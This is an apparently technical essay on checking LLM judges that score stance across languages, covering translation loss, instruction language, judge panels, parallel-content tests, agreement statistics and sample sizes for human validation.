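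Although the correlations were nearly identical across the groups, the judges scored 0.29 points below the linguists in the first group and 0.35 below in the second, with no difference in the third. Taken at face value, this would make the best-supported languages look about 0.3 points worse relative to the least-supported ones. The sampling may explain part of this gap, because the team drew equal numbers of low-, middle- and high-scoring round trips from each group. Truly bad round trips are rare where models translate well, so a low score there is more likely to be the judges' mistake.

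The judges in the study assessed translation quality rather than stance. They compared two English texts, usually with a written note on the meaning to look for, while a stance scorer has one text and no note. The study therefore supports the claim that LLM judges can compare English texts reliably, but it does not show whether a translated answer still expresses the stance of the original.

Several cues to stance are easy to lose:

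- **Hedging.** German can mark a claim as someone else's through the verb alone. "Der Deckel schütze die Mieter" means that the cap protects tenants according to somebody. Translated as "The cap protects tenants", it becomes the writer's own view, and a neutral summary starts to look like support.
- **Politeness.** A Japanese answer may decline a request by calling it 難しい ("difficult"). A literal translation leaves a remark about difficulty, which a scorer may not count as a refusal.
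- **Irony.** "Das hat ja wunderbar geklappt" ("that worked out wonderfully") is often sarcastic in German, and the small word "ja" helps to signal it. English has no direct equivalent, so opposition can come out as praise.

Burkert and colleagues' results suggest that such losses are common. On the harder half of their sentences, scores rescaled to 0–1 averaged 0.63 for a category that includes irony, hedging and indirect speech, compared with 0.79 for simple control sentences. Scores differed much more between languages, with German at 0.88 and Fijian at 0.29. The risk to a stance study is smaller than these figures suggest, because such a study translates each answer once rather than twice and can use the best available translator. The strongest recent models scored about 0.74 on the least-supported languages. Even so, translation loses the most in poorly supported languages, where a team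 has the most reason to use it.

Another comparison provides some evidence against translating first. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, tested four LLM judges with several kinds of instructions. Translating the text into English before judging gave the lowest average correlation with human ratings, 0.32, compared with 0.42 for judging the original text with English instructions. But the only non-English texts with human ratings were machine translations, and translating a clumsy translation into English can remove faults that the judge should find, whereas stance may survive translation better.

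I see little reason to translate German or Spanish answers. For a language that the judge barely handles, a team can score some answers both in the original and in translation, then give bilingual raters the ones where the labels conflict. Agreement between the labels would be encouraging, but both methods could miss the same hedge.

### The judge's instructions

A team that scores the original answers still has to choose the language of the instructions. English instructions keep the definitions identical for every answer, while translated instructions match the answer's language but may shift the definitions. Suppose the English instructions reserve "mostly pro" for answers that are "overwhelmingly" in favor, and the translator writes "überwiegend". The German word means little more than "predominantly", so some answers that would be neutral under the English instructions now count as support.

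Mehrabi and colleagues had models score the same texts, mainly human-written translations, summaries and answers to questions, with instructions in English and in the language of the text. Switching from English raised the average score from one judge, Gemma, by 0.83 on a five-point scale and lowered the average from another, Aya, by 0.32. The effect also varied by language. Aya's scores fell by 2.16 points in Yoruba and rose by 0.02 in Igbo, so the switch alone changed the difference between these two Nigerian languages by more than two points. Native speakers had checked only some of the translated instructions, and bad translations may account for part of these changes.

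*Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri, 2026) reports a clearer advantage for English. Its judges rated the quality of answers in Spanish and Basque, and those tested with English scoring rules consistently came closer to the reference scores than those tested with translated rules. The advantage mostly disappeared on a second set of answers that differed from those in training. English instructions look like the better default, but Gemma was an exception on the machine translations. It agreed best with human raters when the instructions were in the language of the text, while Aya's agreement was at its lowest with such instructions.

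Prompt style also matters. In the study by Mehrabi and colleagues, giving the judge a role, such as an expert evaluator for the task and language, produced the highest average correlation with human ratings, 0.48. Asking it to reason step by step produced the most even scores across languages. But evenness is a poor reason to choose a prompt, because a judge that gave every answer a 4 would also score evenly across languages.

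The thresholds between labels also need care, because a measured difference between languages can depend on them even when the scorer applies them without error. Chalkidis lowered the IssueBench threshold for "mostly" from 90% of a text to about 75%, because a text between those figures has a clear leaning but would count as neutral under the stricter rule. If a model concedes more to the other side in German than in English, the stricter rule classes more of its German posts as neutral.

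### One judge or several

Taking the majority label from several judges guards against the quirks of any one of them. Chalkidis used DeepSeek V4 Pro from China, Mistral Large 3 from the EU and Nemotron 3 Ultra from the US, reasoning that a judge's political leanings affect its labels on contested issues. None came from the developer of an evaluated model. Agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91 for answers to template-built prompts and 0.82 for answers to prompts written by a language model. DeepSeek's labels differed most from those of the other two. The judges agreed least about the war in Ukraine, a topic that calls for judges from different countries.

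Using a Chinese, a French and an American model as scorers addresses political leaning, but it does much less to address language-dependent error, because all three may handle Polish worse than English.

Majority voting does little to close such a gap, even when the judges err independently. If three judges each have the error rates of the earlier scorer that missed much of the Polish support, voting raises sensitivity from 0.95 to 0.99 in English and from 0.70 to 0.78 in Polish, which shrinks the false difference only from 7.5 points to 6.3. If the judges always err on the same answers, the difference stays at 7.5 points. If each judge independently mislabels some Polish construction 60% of the time, voting raises the error rate on it to 65%.

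Real judges share errors. The three judges in M-GATE agreed with one another more closely than the three linguists did (alpha 0.82 against 0.69), yet their average score was 0.21 points below the linguists'. Models from the same family are especially likely to share errors. When Mehrabi and colleagues changed the style of the instructions, the average scores of two Qwen models moved together (correlation 0.82), while Gemma's were almost uncorrelated with those of the other three judges. On a panel of three, two Qwen models could outvote the third judge while adding little more than one independent opinion.

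A panel is more useful if the team also reports the language difference for each judge. A difference that appears with only one of three judges is suspect, but even one that appears with all three may come from an error they share.

### Training a judge on several languages

A team can also try to improve one judge instead of adding more. Zubiaga and colleagues translated 100,000 English training examples into Spanish and Basque and fine-tuned models with eight billion parameters to rate answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the average correlation with the reference scores on a test set built the same way as the training data.

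| Training language | English test | Spanish test | Basque test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No fine-tuning** | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| **English only** | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| **Same language as the test** | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| **All three together** | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

Training on all three languages raised correlations for Spanish and Basque but lowered the English one by about 0.05. This may be worthwhile for a study that compares languages, because the gap between English and Basque falls from 0.20 with English-only training to 0.03. The combined set was also three times as large, so some of the gain may come from the amount of data rather than the mix of languages. Even a high correlation doesn't rule out scores that are consistently too high or too low.

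Starting from a model already adapted to the language also helped. Latxa, a Basque version of Llama, reached 0.76 on the Basque test after training on English examples, compared with 0.72 for an ordinary Llama model trained on Basque examples.

The gains from fine-tuning did not carry over reliably to a different set of answers, which people had scored in English and the team had translated by machine. Fine-tuning helped the small Latxa model but harmed the version with 70 billion parameters. The large model's correlation fell from 0.59 to 0.44 in English and from 0.42 to 0.34 in Basque, and it gave the top score more often with each round of training. GPT-5.2, without fine-tuning, did better than either in every language. These ratings measured quality, so a judge trained on them would also have to generalise to stance. A team with no labelled examples from its own task should therefore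 start with a large general-purpose judge and use its labelling budget to check that judge in each language.

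## Testing a scorer on the same content in several languages

A team can learn a lot about a scorer by testing it on *parallel content* before paying bilingual raters to check its labels. Parallel content is a set of answers that translators have put into each language of the study. The scorer labels every version. All versions of an answer express the same stance, so they should get the same label.

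The test needs no reference labels, because the content is the same in every language and the true difference in stance is therefore zero. If the scorer measures more support in English than in German, the difference is scorer error unless it comes from chance or bad translation.

### Running the test

For a study of English and German, the procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a few hundred answers at random from the study, half from each language.
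2. Translate each answer into the other language, and ask a second bilingual reader to check that hedges, irony and refusals survive.
3. Score both versions with the instructions and settings of the study.
4. Score the originals a second time, to learn how often labels change when the text stays the same.
5. Count the answers whose label changes with the language, separately for each direction.

Some of the texts should be first written in German and others in English. If all the German texts were translations from English, the test would compare translated prose with original prose as well as German with English.

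The repeat run matters because a judge can give different results on identical text. A 2026 survey of multilingual judging, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, cites a study in which a judge ranked the same responses five times in shuffled order. Only 8.4% of the top-ranked responses kept their rank in all five rounds.

Suppose the team scores 200 rent posts in both languages, and the scorer has the error rates of the earlier rent-cap example.

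| | German: supports | German: does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **English: supports** | 100 | 18 | 118 |
| **English: does not** | 4 | 78 | 82 |
| **Total** | 104 | 96 | 200 |

The label changes between languages in 22 posts, or 11%. The scorer labels only the English version as supportive in 18 of them and only the German version in 4, so the rate of support is 7 points higher in English. This net shift contributes to the reported language difference. If 11 posts had changed in each direction, the share of changed labels would be the same, but the net shift would be zero.

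Using the same posts in both languages also makes the test more precise. The 95% interval for the shift runs from about 2.5 to 11.5 points, whereas it would run from about −3 to 17 with two unrelated sets of 200 answers.

The result applies only to studies with a similar mix of answers. If 20% of the posts supported the cap, the same scorer would measure 23% in English and 24% in German, so the test would show almost no shift. A team that tests on whatever parallel text is available can therefore approve a scorer that will distort its study's results by seven points. Starting from answers that already have human labels, such as the 500 English ones behind IssueBench, helps. Each label carries over to the translation, so the team can measure the scorer's sensitivity and specificity in every new language by translating the answers, without labelling them again.

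### What a pass leaves open

A scorer can pass this test by making the same mistakes in every language. If it labels every "mostly pro" post as neutral in both English and German, its labels match across the two languages, but the measured support rates are too low in both. Such shared errors can still distort a comparison between languages, though usually less than unequal errors do.

Translations also differ from what models write. A model answering in German might put its concession first, as in "Zwar bauen manche Vermieter dann weniger, aber der Deckel schützt die Mieter" ("Admittedly some landlords then build less, but the cap protects tenants"). A translator working from an English post that ends with its concession will probably keep the English order, so the translated posts will contain few such sentences. A scorer that misreads "zwar … aber" could therefore pass on translated German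 but fail on the German in the study. The first step includes German originals to catch this problem.

A scorer can also fail this test without making an error. If the translator dropped a hedge, the label should change. Bilingual readers should check the answers whose labels changed, which in the example means reading 22 posts instead of 200.

Edits with a known effect can reveal mistakes that a scorer makes in every language. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) made good answers worse in controlled ways, for instance by cutting sentences, corrupting numbers or repeating text, and had a small Qwen model pick the better version. The model chose correctly in 84% of cases in Hindi, 82% in English, 77% in Arabic and 66% in Swahili. When KC swapped the order of the two versions, the model kept the same choice for only 48% of the Swahili pairs, compared with 63% of the English ones.

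These figures are rough. Each language had only ten original answers, and the answers were not translations of one another. One of the edits removes capitalised and name-like words, but the Hindi and Arabic scripts have no capitals. The paper also reports a 23-point gap between Hindi and Swahili on its combined reliability score, but the scores in its table, 0.714 and 0.550, differ by 16.4 points.

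The method transfers well to stance scoring. Under the IssueBench rules, a post that mentions even one drawback can't be labelled "only pro". A team could add a sentence about a drawback to 100 "only pro" posts in each language and count how often the label changes. If it changes for 95 English posts and 70 German ones, the scorer misses more of the added drawbacks in German than in English.

### Half a point between languages

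The most detailed parallel-content test is of quality ratings. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave eight automatic evaluators the same prompts and answers in 23 languages. Four were LLM judges, which rated each answer from 1 to 5, and four were *reward models*, which output a continuous score and are normally used to help train other models. The prompts and answers came from a benchmark that has a better and a worse answer to each prompt, professionally translated into 22 languages. The study used the worse answers because their scores are more spread out.

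The judges' average score ranged from 3.20 in Italian to 3.71 in Hindi, with English at 3.25. The reward models scored English lowest and Greek highest, about one standard deviation apart. Languages with fewer web pages tended to get higher scores. For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's share of web pages and its score was −0.81, where −1 would mean a perfectly reversed order.

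Two other judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern. Their highest- and lowest-scored languages differed by 0.55 to 1.28 points, depending on the judge and the type of prompt.

"Lower-resource" is relative here. The benchmark classes all 23 languages as high- or mid-resource, so the pattern may not extend to Yoruba or Balochi.

Judges also differ widely, which the averages don't show, so an offset measured for one judge does not reliably predict another's. Qwen 2.5 scored Hindi 0.60 points above English, but M-Prometheus, the one evaluator trained specifically to judge in several languages, scored it only 0.26 points above. On safety prompts, however, M-Prometheus scored Arabic 0.76 points below English.

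Zhou and colleagues translated the judges' instructions along with the answers, so part of the judges' shift could come from the instructions. The reward models had no instructions and still favoured many of the same languages, so the instructions probably don't explain the whole shift.

It is unclear how much of this applies to stance. A lenient judge gives higher quality scores, but leniency doesn't favor either end of a stance scale. The closest parallel is a label such as "acceptable" or "safe", where leniency in one language directly raises the share of responses given that label. For support and opposition, the study gives good reason to suspect that scores shift between languages, but no way to predict the direction.

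### Why correct rankings can hide a shifted scale

Researchers often validate evaluators by *pairwise accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the better answer scores at least as high as the worse one. An evaluator can have perfect pairwise accuracy in each of two languages even if its scores are not comparable between them.

Suppose a judge rates how strongly posts support a rent cap and adds half a point to the score of every German post. The study counts a post as supportive if it scores 3.5 or more. Each row shows two posts, with the more supportive one first.

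| Pair | English scores | German scores |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4.2 and 3.1 | 4.7 and 3.6 |
| **B** | 3.8 and 2.6 | 4.3 and 3.1 |
| **C** | 3.3 and 2.2 | 3.8 and 2.7 |

The judge ranks all three pairs correctly in both languages. But it counts two of the six English posts as support and four of the six German ones, so the measured support rate is 33% in English and 67% in German. The ranking cannot reveal this shift because it depends only on the difference between the two scores in each pair. If the language adds a constant *c* to both scores, their difference stays the same: (s₁ + c) − (s₂ + c) = s₁ − s₂.

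A merged stance label works like the threshold in this example. If a scorer's scale shifts slightly in one language, borderline posts in that language will cross the line between "neutral" and "mostly pro".

Zhou and colleagues measured the size of this effect by applying one threshold, the median score, to all languages. For the reward models, the gap in acceptance rates between the most and least accepted language averaged 20 points on reasoning prompts and 43 points on difficult chat prompts. Pairwise accuracy barely reflected these gaps. One reward model ranked 93% of safety pairs correctly in English and 87% in Ukrainian, but it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

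The paper describes accuracy as above 90%, but only one of the eight evaluators averaged that high, and the others averaged between 80% and 89%. The paper's argument doesn't depend on the 90% figure, because acceptance rates still differed by up to 34 points among results with accuracy above 95%. A threshold at the median probably makes the gap look large, because many answers score close to the median.

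Subtracting each language's average offset cut the mean acceptance gap from 33.4 to 11.6 points. The remaining gap is there because scores are more spread out in some languages than in others, and because the language affects some answers more than others.

Subtracting a language's offset from its scores is safe only if the offset was measured on the same content in each language. In a study's own answers, the German average may be higher because the model really is more supportive in German, and subtracting the difference would erase that finding. Separate thresholds for each language also fail when software misidentifies the language of a text.

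### Is the judge's uncertainty the cause?

The higher scores in languages the judge has seen less of may be surprising, since models usually perform worse in those languages and might be expected to score more strictly or erratically. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a judge applies a lower standard when it is uncertain what good text looks like in a language.

They measured uncertainty mainly as a model's total surprisal on an answer, the sum of −log(probability) over its *tokens* (word pieces). Since the answers have the same meaning in every language, a higher total suggests that the language is less familiar to the model. Across the 23 languages, average surprisal and average reward-model score had a rank correlation of 0.81. Other measures gave similar results. For two of the LLM judges, the team sampled five verdicts per answer and measured how much the verdicts differed. Languages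 with more variation got higher scores, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.65.

There is also strong evidence that uncertainty is not the full explanation. If it drove the scores, more surprising answers should also score higher *within* a language. On the difficult chat prompts, they scored higher with one reward model in all 23 languages, but lower with another in all 23. In 15 of 16 combinations of reward model and prompt type, language still predicted scores after the team controlled for surprise. The main measure, total surprise, is also open to dispute, because dividing it by the number of tokens makes the differences between languages almost vanish. The team argues that this division hides the effect, because models split unfamiliar languages into more tokens.

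With only 23 languages, it is hard to separate uncertainty from other factors that vary with it, including script and translation quality. The evidence supports an association but does not establish its cause.

Text in unfamiliar languages does not always score higher. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) asked judges to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer. When the question and only one of the answers were in English, most judges leaned towards the English answer. One judge that the team examined closely slightly favoured less surprising answers, which is the reverse of the pattern in the reward-model scores. Here too, surprise explained only part of the preference. The paper also cites several earlier studies in which judges gave lower scores to text in low-resource languages.

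The direction of the shift can depend on the prompt. With one style of instructions, the four judges tested by Mehrabi and colleagues scored English answers to questions 0.20 points below those in low-resource languages. With another style, they scored English 0.25 points above. Both prompts were used on the same texts, so the texts cannot explain the reversal. A team therefore has to measure the shift for its own judge and instructions.

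### What a kappa of 0.3 means

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found low agreement between languages. They ran five judges on parallel data for five tasks, covering 25 languages in all. The judges labelled each answer as correct or incorrect and, in a second run, graded it from 1 to 5. Fu and Liu measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, treating each language as a separate rater. They report an average of about 0.3, but the values in their main table average 0.24 for the correct/incorrect labels and 0.17 for the grades.

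A kappa of 0.3 sounds as if the judges changed their minds constantly. But every answer in the test was a correct reference answer, so most labels were "correct", and kappa behaves oddly when one label dominates. Its formula is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On the question-answering dataset XQuAD, GPT-3.5 labelled 97.67% of the answers as correct, and the kappa for agreement between its labels across languages was 0.14. Two of its labels drawn at random would match with a probability of 0.9767² + 0.0233², or about 0.954. A kappa of 0.14 therefore implies that its labels in any two languages matched, on average, on a proportion of 0.954 + 0.14 × 0.046 of the items, or about 96%.

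The same calculation for other results gives a very different ranking from kappa. The last column follows from the published accuracy and kappa.

| Judge and task | Labelled correct | Kappa | Implied agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, question answering | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| GPT-4o, question answering | 92.0% | 0.37 | 91% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |
| Llama 3.3, question answering | 79.0% | 0.07 | 69% |
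| Llama 3.3, translation | 53.6% | 0.15 | 58% |

The first and last rows have almost the same kappa, although the languages agree on 96% of items in one and 58% in the other. GPT-4o's highest kappa is on the task where it wrongly rejected a third of the answers.

Kappa is also misleading when every answer is correct, because a judge can reach a kappa of 1 only by making some mistakes and repeating them on the same items in every language. A judge that never erred would give every answer the same score, so chance agreement would be 1 and kappa would be undefined (zero divided by zero). Mehrabi and colleagues, who also scored mostly reference texts, saw kappa fall towards zero despite substantial raw agreement and attributed this to the skewed scores.

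Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is still useful because raw agreement can be high even when a scorer assigns labels at random. Suppose a model refuses 1% of requests and a scorer gives the refusal label to a random 1% of answers in each language. The labels will match across languages on about 98% of items, but kappa will be near zero. Neither figure shows whether labels change mostly in one direction between languages, which is what distorts a comparison. A report of a parallel-content test should give the rate of each label in each language first, and then agreement with and without the correction for chance.

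Fu and Liu's data show real inconsistency. Agreement of 58% or 69% is poor, and judges' labels in languages such as Telugu matched their English labels less closely than those in Spanish or German did. Fu and Liu's conclusions about what improves a judge, including that larger models and multilingual training bring no clear benefit, are weaker because they rest on comparing kappas from sets with different mixes of labels.

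Fu and Liu propose taking a majority vote of Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5 and Aya Expanse. On XQuAD the vote reached a kappa of 0.32, compared with 0.07 for Llama 3.3 alone. But they compare the vote with its worst member. The vote beat its best member in only two of ten comparisons, so voting mainly protects a team that would otherwise have picked a bad judge.

*When Languages Disagree* (2026) tests a method for improving judges. The method raised Fleiss' kappa from 0.22 to 0.39 on one benchmark. The judges also became more accurate, which matters because a judge can become more consistent by making the same mistakes in every language.

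### Some labels survive translation better than others

A scorer may be consistent across languages on one label but not on another. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 356 English prompts. Of these, 300 asked either for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for automated decisions about people, and 56 concerned overt harms such as violence. They used Google Translate to translate the prompts and answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. Six LLM judges then answered six yes-or-no questions about every version, including whether the answer refused, whether it was safe, and whether it was culturally sensitive.

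The refusal label is another case where a chance-corrected figure can mislead. On the advice prompts, Command A had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.00 across languages, although its labels matched in 99.89% of comparisons. A judge that labels 300 answers in six languages and assigns "refusal" only once in 1,800 labels would produce the same two figures. Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost the same raw agreement, 99.88%, but an alpha of 0.86.

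The model refused the prompts about overt harm often enough for a proper test, and on those prompts alpha for refusal was between 0.86 and 0.99 for all six judges. Refusals usually contain an explicit statement, which translation preserves.

Labels that require more interpretation were less stable. Gemini's verdicts on cultural sensitivity matched in only 58% of comparisons on the harm prompts, and Command A's verdicts on whether an advice answer contained enough warnings matched in 70%. In one case, Gemini labeled a Hindi answer unsafe because it lacked warnings, but labeled the English original safe although it lacked them too. The team did not check the translations thoroughly, so some labels may have changed correctly because the translation altered the text. Such changes are unlikely to explain the Hindi case, because both versions lacked warnings.

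On a stance scale, "refusal" resembles the stable labels, and the border between "neutral" and "mostly pro" resembles the unstable ones. A team should therefore test each label separately, because a scorer that scores refusals the same way in ten languages may still score concessions differently in each.

A judge could be fairly consistent across languages and still define safety differently from the other judges. On the advice prompts, alpha between judges for "safe" was close to zero in every language, including English. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of these answers unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice, while most of the other judges usually accepted them.

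### Comparable answers in place of translations

Some researchers avoid translated text by asking models to write under identical conditions in each language. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal (2026) had six models write customer-support dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian, with the same settings for industry, problem and length. GPT-5-mini rated 100 dialogues per model in each language. Chung and Freienthal reasoned that a judge that works the same way in all three languages should rank the six models in the same order.

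Chung and Freienthal found stable rankings across languages for grammar, readability and fluency, but not for coherence (whether a conversation makes sense as a whole). They measured stability with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. For coherence, tau was −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian and −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian. They conclude that judgments about whole conversations do not transfer between languages without calibration.

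Their published averages do not fit this result. By those averages, the Estonian and Finnish coherence rankings differ only in the order of the top two models, which gives a tau of 0.87. The Hungarian ranking is also nearly the same, with a tie for first place. The appendix describes coherence as stable between Finnish and Hungarian, contrary to the main text. Until someone resolves this conflict, the study is weak evidence that judges fail on coherence.

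All six models scored lower on grammar in Estonian than in Finnish, by between 0.11 and 0.69 points. Because their order hardly changed, the scores look stable when measured by rankings or pairwise accuracy. The lower scores could be due to a stricter judge or worse Estonian. Chung and Freienthal acknowledge that the models may write less well in some of the languages and that they cannot rule out differences in conversation quality. Native speakers did find the Estonian dialogues logical but unnatural, with phrases that sounded translated from English.

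Unlike parallel content, this design has the judge read text that models actually wrote in the language, but the true difference between languages is no longer known to be zero. The design would be of little use by itself for stance, because the purpose of the study is to find out whether a model takes the same position in two languages.

### Instructions and newer judges

The parallel-content test also helps to choose the language of the scorer's instructions. Scoring every English and German answer with both English and German instructions gives four sets of labels. If the same answer's label changes with the instructions, the answer's language cannot be the reason.

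In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the same English answers on thirteen number ranges, with grading instructions in English, Korean, Chinese or Japanese. They rescaled all grades to 0–100 and compared each with the grade on a 0–5 scale. On an instruction-following benchmark, 26% of grades differed from the 0–5 grade by more than 10 points when the instructions were in English, and about 34% did when they were in Korean, Chinese or Japanese. On a mathematics benchmark, grades were also less stable with Korean instructions than with English ones, but they were more stable with Chinese or Japanese ones.

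The language of the instructions also affected how often the judge gave the top score. On an unusual scale from 0.74 to 1.48, it gave the maximum to 34% of answers with English instructions, 14% with Chinese ones and 39% with Japanese ones. Few stance studies would use such a scale, and named labels may be less affected, but translating the instructions could still change how often a judge gives the top label.

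Better judges may reduce these problems. Kim and colleagues also tested models released in 2026, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Moving from the 0–5 scale to the unusual one changed 12.7% of GPT-5.4's grades by more than 10 points, compared with 22.7% for GPT-5-mini and 99.1% for the small Llama 3.1 8B. This comparison did not vary the language, however. The judges that Zhou and colleagues, Fu and Liu, Vishnubhotla and colleagues, and Chung and Freienthal tested across languages all date from 2025 or earlier, so current judges may have lower error rates. A few hundred translated answers would be enough to measure the error for any particular judge and pair of languages.

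## Validating the scorer against human raters in each language

To measure how often a scorer is wrong about the answers a study collected, the team has to compare its labels for some of those answers with labels from people who read each language. Translated answers can't provide this error rate, though they can show whether the scorer treats two languages alike.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

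The team should first decide which number it will publish, because a scorer can get one number right and another wrong. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, had small language models debate abortion, climate policy, immigration and elections in English. A Gemma model placed each text on a seven-step scale from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for), and one of the researchers labelled 1,473 randomly drawn texts by hand. The two labels matched exactly for 61.8% of the texts and were at most one step apart for 92.5%.

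The team also reported the signed error, which was close to zero except on abortion (−0.109) and on texts written by Qwen (−0.129). The scorer therefore makes Qwen look more opposed than it is, by over a third of a step, and any comparison between Qwen and the other models includes that error.

But the study's main result is about how far apart the debaters' stances are, measured by their variance. In 391 of the 562 disagreements, the scorer's label was more extreme than the human one. Such errors cancel out in the mean when the two sides are balanced, but they still increase the variance. The variance was lower in all four conditions when the team used the debaters' self-declared stances instead. By either measure, groups lost more variety than isolated debaters in 98 of 108 runs, so the main finding held. Still, a signed error for the variance would have been more useful here than one for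 the mean.

Once the number is fixed, the team draws answers at random within each language and each evaluated model. Sampling from every model avoids a gap in *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), where the human check left out the models on whose answers the LLM judges disagreed most. The study used three judges to score English answers by ten models on political issues, and checked the judges against people on 200 answers, all from the seven open-weight models. Any two judges chose the same side (for, against or neutral) on 70% to 78% of the open-weight models' answers, but on only 40% to 58% of answers from the three closed models.

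Answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so 250 answers to ten prompts contain much less information than 250 answers to 250 prompts. Drawing at most one answer per prompt avoids this problem.

At least two fluent speakers of each language then label the sample independently, using the same written guide. They should not see the scorer's label or the name of the evaluated model. It helps if they practice first. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked people from five African communities to judge how well AI-generated stories fitted their culture. Before judging the 40 stories that counted, the raters had an hour's introduction, spent a week on 20 practice stories, and met for another hour to discuss where they had agreed and disagreed.

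When two raters disagree, they can discuss the answer or let a third rater decide. The team should keep the original labels, because agreement reached after discussion is weak evidence that the guide was clear. The team then publishes a confusion table and a signed error, with an interval, for each language and model.

### How many answers to label

Suppose a model refuses 10% of requests in German, and the team labels 250 random answers. About 25 of them will be refusals, and only those 25 tell the team anything about sensitivity. If the scorer caught 20 of them, estimated sensitivity is 0.80, and its 95% interval extends in each direction by

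1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 25) = 0.16

The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 0.64 to 0.96, or from 0.61 to 0.91 by the Wilson method, which works better for small samples. Narrowing the interval to ±5 points would take about 246 refusals (1.96² × 0.16 / 0.05²). If 10% of answers are refusals, that means labelling about 2,460 random answers in each language.

The signed error needs far fewer, because every answer contributes to it. If *f* is the share of all answers that are false positives and *m* the share that are misses, the signed error is f − m, and its interval extends by

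1.96 × √((f + m − (f − m)²) / n)

With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the scorer wrongly marks 4.5% of all answers as refusals (f) and misses refusals in another 2% (m). The measured refusal rate is therefore 2.5 points too high, and 250 answers are enough to estimate this error to within 3.1 points.

A comparison between two languages involves the scorer's signed error in each, and the uncertainties in both contribute to the uncertainty in the difference. If the scorer is about equally good in both languages, 250 labelled answers in each are enough to estimate the distortion of the difference to within 4.4 points. Reducing this to 2 points takes about 1,240 answers per language. For the rent posts, where the scorer created a false difference of seven points, 200 labelled answers in each language would yield an estimate of about 7 ± 6. The team would know that the scorer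 distorts the comparison, but the distortion could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 13 points.

The drawback of the smaller sample is that the signed error it estimates applies only to the mix of answers the team sampled, because signed error changes with prevalence. A team that plans to use the scorer on other models or topics still needs to know the scorer's sensitivity and specificity.

### Oversampling, and the weights it requires

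The team can use the scorer's labels to choose which answers people should read. At the same error rates, the scorer would mark 1,250 of 10,000 German answers as refusals, of which 800 really are, and miss 200 refusals among the other 8,750. If the team labels 125 randomly chosen answers from each group, it can expect to find about 83 real refusals, compared with 25 in a random sample of 250 from all 10,000.

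However, these 250 answers are no longer representative of the study's answers. Without weighting, they give a sensitivity of 80/83, or 0.96, and a signed error of +17 points. To correct for this, the team weights each answer by one divided by its probability of selection. An answer from the first group had a 1 in 10 chance of selection, so it counts as 10 answers, and one from the second had a 1 in 70 chance, so it counts as 70. The weighted totals are 800 refusals caught and 200 missed, so sensitivity is again 0.80.

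A sample enriched with hard cases, like Crayton's difficult audit, needs weights for the same reason. If someone picked answers because they looked difficult, the selection probabilities are unknown and weighting can't correct the sample.

Oversampling the answers that the scorer labels as refusals narrows the interval for the signed error from ±3.1 points to ±2.5. A random sample would need about 390 answers to do the same. Oversampling doesn't make the sensitivity estimate more precise, even though the sample contains three times as many refusals, because that estimate depends on the refusals the scorer misses. The sample will contain only about three of those, and each one counts as 70.

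The team can therefore find more misses by checking the answers where they are likely to be. Suppose a second judge marks 400 of the 8,750 remaining answers as refusals, including 160 of the 200 misses. The team can treat these 400 as a separate group and sample them more heavily.

| 250 labelled answers | Sensitivity | Signed error |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random | ±16 points | ±3.1 points |
| 125 that the scorer marked as refusals, 125 others | ±18 points | ±2.5 points |
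| 50 that the scorer marked, 50 that only the second judge marked, 150 others | ±9 points | ±2.0 points |

A random sample would need more than 600 answers to match either figure in the last row. The ±9 is rough, because the 150 other answers will usually contain one miss or none, and a single miss there moves the estimate by four or five points. If the second judge is also poor at German, it will flag fewer of the misses. The weights will still prevent bias, but the team will gain less precision.

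### A judge tested in ten languages

Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report a joint exercise by AI safety institutes and other government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The participants tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, with prompts about privacy, intellectual property, and violent and non-violent crime. They also used *jailbreaking* prompts, which are designed to trick a model into breaking its rules. They translated over 6,000 prompts for the exercise.

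A third, unnamed model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Raters at the participating institutes then labelled the answers in their own languages. A discrepancy in the table means that the rater's label differed from the judge's.

| Language | Discrepancy rate | What the raters noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% | The judge missed many refusals and unacceptable answers |
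| Telugu | 15.0% | Many answers were in English or unrelated to the prompt |
| Mandarin | 10.6% | Acceptability caused more disagreement than in English, and refusal less |
| Farsi | 8.9% | The judge overlooked refusals that came after the opening |
| French | 8.3% | About 3% disagreement on acceptability, 8% on refusal |
| Korean | 6.7% | Human reviewers often disagreed with one another too |
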